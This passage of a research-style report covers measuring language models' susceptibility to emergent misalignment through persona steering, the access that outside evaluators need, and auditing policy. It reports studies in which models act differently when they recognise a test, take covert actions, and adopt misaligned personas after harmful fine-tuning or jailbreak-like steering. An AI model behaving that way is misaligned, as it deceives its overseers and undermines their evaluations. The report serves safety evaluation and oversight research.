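The evaluator should use the same persona direction, taken from the original model, for both the slope and the dose, and express both quantities in units of the typical activation norm. The score would apply to one training method at a time, because neither the slope nor the dose changes between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

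The onset dose might be redundant with the slope of the loss. If a model responds strongly to a persona direction, steering along it probably changes both its answers and its loss a lot, so a low onset dose and a steep slope could often occur together. The slope would then contain most of the same information, and measuring it takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate answers.

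To find out, an evaluator could fine-tune many models on several datasets, count the steps until each run passes a misalignment threshold, and fit

log(steps) = k + b × log(onset dose) − c × log(pull)

The linear model predicts that b and c are both about 1. If b is close to zero, the dose adds no predictive information once the pull is known. The logarithm of the pull is undefined when the pull is zero or less, so the evaluator would set those runs aside and check separately that they rarely become misaligned. Runs that never pass the threshold are censored and need the same treatment as censored doses.

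The evaluator should test the fit on models that weren't used to produce it. This means leaving out all the runs of one model, predicting them from the other models' runs, repeating this for every model, and comparing the errors with and without the dose as a predictor. Leaving out single runs would make the test too easy, because a model has the same dose in all its runs. Twelve models trained on ten datasets give 120 runs but only 12 doses. Shuffling the doses among the models a thousand times shows how much improvement to expect by chance, and the real doses should reduce the error more than at least 95% of the shuffles do.

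A short trial fine-tune should be a baseline for the dose, alongside the obvious ones of model size and the pull alone. In Nadaf's runs, the movement that the first-step reading could predict had already happened by step 20. If 20 steps of real training predict the outcome better than a steering sweep of several thousand answers, an evaluator who can fine-tune the model has little reason to measure the dose.

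## What model access the measurement requires

Developers of closed models, who keep the weights private, are more likely to offer outsiders a fine-tuning service than to let them steer the model. The table lists kinds of access, roughly from least to most, and the steps each one allows.

| Access | What the evaluator can measure |
| --- | --- |
| Text sampling | Misalignment rate at zero dose, with and without trigger prompts |
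| Token probabilities | Gap between an aligned and a misaligned answer at zero dose |
| Fine-tuning service | Susceptibility, for the recipes the service allows |
| Reading activations | Persona direction, typical activation norm, projection difference |
| Writing activations | Onset dose, coherence limit and controls; with token probabilities, also sensitivity and loss slope |
| Gradients | First-step reading, and a search for a shorter effective vector |
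| Internals of paired checkpoints, before and after training | Directions and features that training strengthens, and the training drift |

Measuring the steering strength needed to bring out a misaligned persona requires write access to the model's activations while it generates text. An evaluator who can only read the activations can extract a persona vector but can't test how the model behaves when steered along it. With token probabilities, an evaluator can calculate how much more likely one answer is than another, but not how quickly that difference would shrink as steering strength increases.

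The levels of access are not strictly ordered. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that anyone with the weights can obtain token probabilities. However, a fine-tuning service returns no activations.

Policy papers usually sort access into black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some internals) and white-box (everything), but they don't always agree on what each category includes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) excludes it from grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also class reading activations as grey-box and changing them as white-box. An evaluator who wants to run a sweep should therefore ask explicitly for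 write access to activations.

### Fine-tuning without steering

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, a closed model, without access to its activations. Other outsiders can do the same with any model whose developer sells fine-tuning. They fine-tune one copy on harmful data and another on harmless control data, and the difference in misalignment directly measures the model's susceptibility to emergent misalignment.

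The result depends on the provider's service as well as the model, because the provider may add safeguards during training. Kaczér and colleagues tested several that a provider could realistically use. One penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions. It prevents broad misalignment but also stops the model from learning the narrow harmful task, so an outsider might notice it. The safeguard that worked best adds automatically selected safety examples to the training data. The model still learns the narrow task, so an outsider could not easily tell it from a model that resists misalignment by itself.

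This hardly matters to customers, who only get the service with its safeguards, but it matters a lot if someone steals the weights or if the developer's own staff train the model without the safeguards.

### Who has a sparse autoencoder

With a sparse autoencoder, the evaluator doesn't have to guess in advance what the harmful character is like. The autoencoder can also separate kinds of misalignment that a single "evil" vector might blend together. Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with its three strongest features on the same prompt. One made the model express a wish for the whole world to worship it, another produced strict moral rules about gender, and the third produced rhetoric about mobilising the masses.

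Most features are unsuitable for this measurement. Only about 20% of the candidates that Vetter and colleagues picked by hand caused misalignment. They also tested features chosen at random from the 200 that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened most. The average best misalignment rate for these random features was 0.06% to 0.20% in three models, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the hand-picked features.

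Each autoencoder fits one layer of one model, and training it requires a large supply of that model's activations. For a closed model, that usually means only the developer can make one. OpenAI trained its own on the base model underlying GPT-4o, because it expected the important features to have formed during pretraining. Public autoencoders exist for some open models, including the four that Vetter and colleagues studied:

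| Model | Features | Layers examined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 131,000 | 7, 11 and 15 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 131,000 | 11 and 15 of 28 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 131,000 | 9 and 20 of 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct | 262,000 | 31 and 40 of 62 |

A few hundred answers and read access to one layer are enough to compute a persona vector, without an autoencoder.

### What outside evaluators can do in late 2026

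As of December 2026, no outside evaluator appears to have published a persona sweep on a closed frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to black-box querying and dependent on the developer's discretion, and access to internals as "currently highly limited".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is better placed than most to get access to models. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). In one study, the institute used a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding assistant in a simulated AI lab and checked whether it sabotaged safety research. In another, described in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026), it tested models with their cyber misuse filters disabled. Ordinary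 customers don't get either kind of access, but neither test depends on changing a model's activations.

Even this access is voluntary. Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Hurel and colleagues report that the government refocused the center's mandate on national security in 2025.

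The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring internal access. Developers who sign it commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, which Hurel and colleagues say includes internal components where appropriate. The Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. It mentions three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues interpret the third as corresponding to white-box access, which would allow steering, but they expect the standards to change.

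The Code is more specific about access for a developer's own evaluators. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an appendix under which adequate access for in-house teams includes activations and gradients, as appropriate. A developer could probably sign the Code, steer its models internally and still refuse to let outsiders steer them.

Time is another constraint. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. At the speed Vetter and colleagues reported for Gemma 3 27B, a sweep along a single direction, without any controls, would take two or three of those days.

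Illinois has gone further than other US states by requiring outside audits. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain any deviations and recommend improvements (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor can probably do that without steering a model, so the audit requirement looks like a weak basis for demanding write access.

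The law may at least simplify early access. In a version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly published before it became law, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it.

### Running a sweep without the weights

An evaluator can run a sweep without having a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an interface that lets auditors run any internal procedure on a model without being able to copy its parameters. A steering interface would be a narrower version, where the evaluator would send a prompt, a layer, a vector and a strength, and receive the steered answer.

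The measurement could be done without revealing much about the model. Suppose the evaluator extracts a persona vector from 200 answers of 300 tokens each, in a model with 5,120 numbers per token. The raw activations at one layer contain about 307 million numbers, but the vector has only 5,120. The developer's server could do the averaging and return just the vector. The server could even keep the vector and let the evaluator refer to it by name, as long as the server also reports the steering strength in units of the typical activation norm.

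The evaluator would have to trust that the interface runs the right model and adds the full-length vector at the stated layer. Two easy tests can partly check this. Steering towards a harmless trait should produce that trait, and steering very strongly should make the text incoherent. A hidden filter on malicious answers is harder to detect, because steering towards harmless traits would still work while the misalignment rate stayed low, as it would in a robust model. Token probabilities for fixed written answers would help, since a filter on generated text wouldn't change them.

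Alternatively, the developer could run the sweep. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors have full access to a mock model, build their tests on it and submit them to run on the real model. An open model could serve as the mock. The evaluator's code would then have to adapt to a model whose internals the evaluator has never seen. It would need to pick the layer by relative depth, measure the activation norm and find the coherence limit without anyone adjusting the settings.

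This arrangement requires evaluators to trust the developer more. The developer could run the sweep several times and report only the highest onset dose, or run it on a safer version of the model. Evaluators can limit the first problem by fixing the test plan in advance, withholding the test questions until the day of the run, and requiring every raw answer so they can judge the answers themselves. These steps don't prove which model produced the answers.

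A bare assurance about doses would be weaker still, because it would give the evaluator no curve to examine. Charnock and colleagues mention a similar assurance, in which OpenAI once confirmed to METR, an outside evaluator, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

Evaluators could also work at the developer's premises, where they can inspect the code and watch it run. Casper and colleagues give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Evaluators would still have to trust the developer to give customers the same model, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in the weeks before release.

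### Security concerns and the case for access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about sharing weights and activations. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers unrestricted access to the files of its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Activations can leak information too. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations could let an outsider reconstruct a model's parameters.

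In a Google-supported project, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated the security risks of different kinds of access. They rated write access to a model's internals as the riskiest, scoring it "high" for manipulating the model, bypassing its safety controls and putting it to harmful use. Read access scored "high" for theft and accidental exposure. The researchers describe these ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

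Their category of write access combines steering with fine-tuning the weights and altering safety controls. Altered weights can affect everyone who later uses the model, whereas steering affects only the answers generated while it is on. An interface that allows only steering therefore probably deserves a lower rating for manipulation, but not for bypassing safety controls, since a persona sweep is meant to make the model malicious.

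Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting an interface to the agreed task, logging each session and making credentials expire automatically. For a sweep, the developer could also restrict the prompts to an approved list. That would prevent anyone from asking a steered model for help with a weapon, but the evaluator would be unable to follow up on a surprising answer.

Apollo Research argues for access on the grounds that models can recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo tests models for frontier developers, so it has an interest in the matter. When researchers removed signs of evaluation awareness from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another test, adding such signs lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

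According to Apollo Research, Anthropic used steering to suppress internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Separate measurements of Mythos Preview's activations found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the rate at which the model mentioned being tested was only 0.8%.

These experiments show that a major developer can already steer its frontier models during safety tests, though they don't measure a persona dose. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get equivalent functions whenever a developer steers in-house. An interface that offered only the developer's own evaluation-awareness vector wouldn't be enough for a persona sweep. The evaluator would need to supply a persona vector or have the server extract one.

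Evaluation awareness could also distort the onset dose. A model that recognises the standard questions might answer them more carefully, which would raise the dose even if the persona were no further away. An evaluator with enough access could repeat the sweep while suppressing evaluation awareness. If the onset dose fell sharply, the first sweep probably overestimated the model's distance from the persona.

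Some evidence also suggests that steering can reveal problems that prompts miss. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) compares the two on four decision-making tasks. Steering exposed substantial bias that the standard black-box test often didn't detect, and the bias scores were more consistent across vectors from different sources. The study concerns bias, so it doesn't show that persona doses would be equally consistent.

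### Open models as stand-ins

An outsider without access to a closed model has to study open models and decide how much of what they find applies to the closed one. Similar personas seem to appear in both. The Gemma 3 27B feature that caused the most misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiments responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that ask the assistant to be "uncensored" or "evil". OpenAI found that the misaligned persona feature in the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o is most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an abnormal persona.

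The numbers are much less likely to carry over to closed models. Steering results varied widely among Vetter and colleagues' four open models, even between the two from the same family. Gilg and colleagues had trouble steering a large mixture-of-experts model, and a closed model may have a similar design. An open model's dose is therefore a poor estimate of any particular closed model's dose. An open model from the same developer might be a better guide, but outsiders can't tell how much training the two models share.

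Open models are much more useful for testing the prediction claim because researchers can both steer and fine-tune them. If low doses correlated with high susceptibility across many open models of different families and sizes, evaluators would have a strong argument for asking developers of closed models to run the sweep.

A closed model with a fine-tuning service could then provide a further test. The developer would measure the onset dose, and outsiders would measure susceptibility through the service, with any training safeguards switched off. The outsiders wouldn't need access to the model's activations. Each side would record its results before seeing the other's, so the developer couldn't adjust the reported dose to fit the fine-tuning results.
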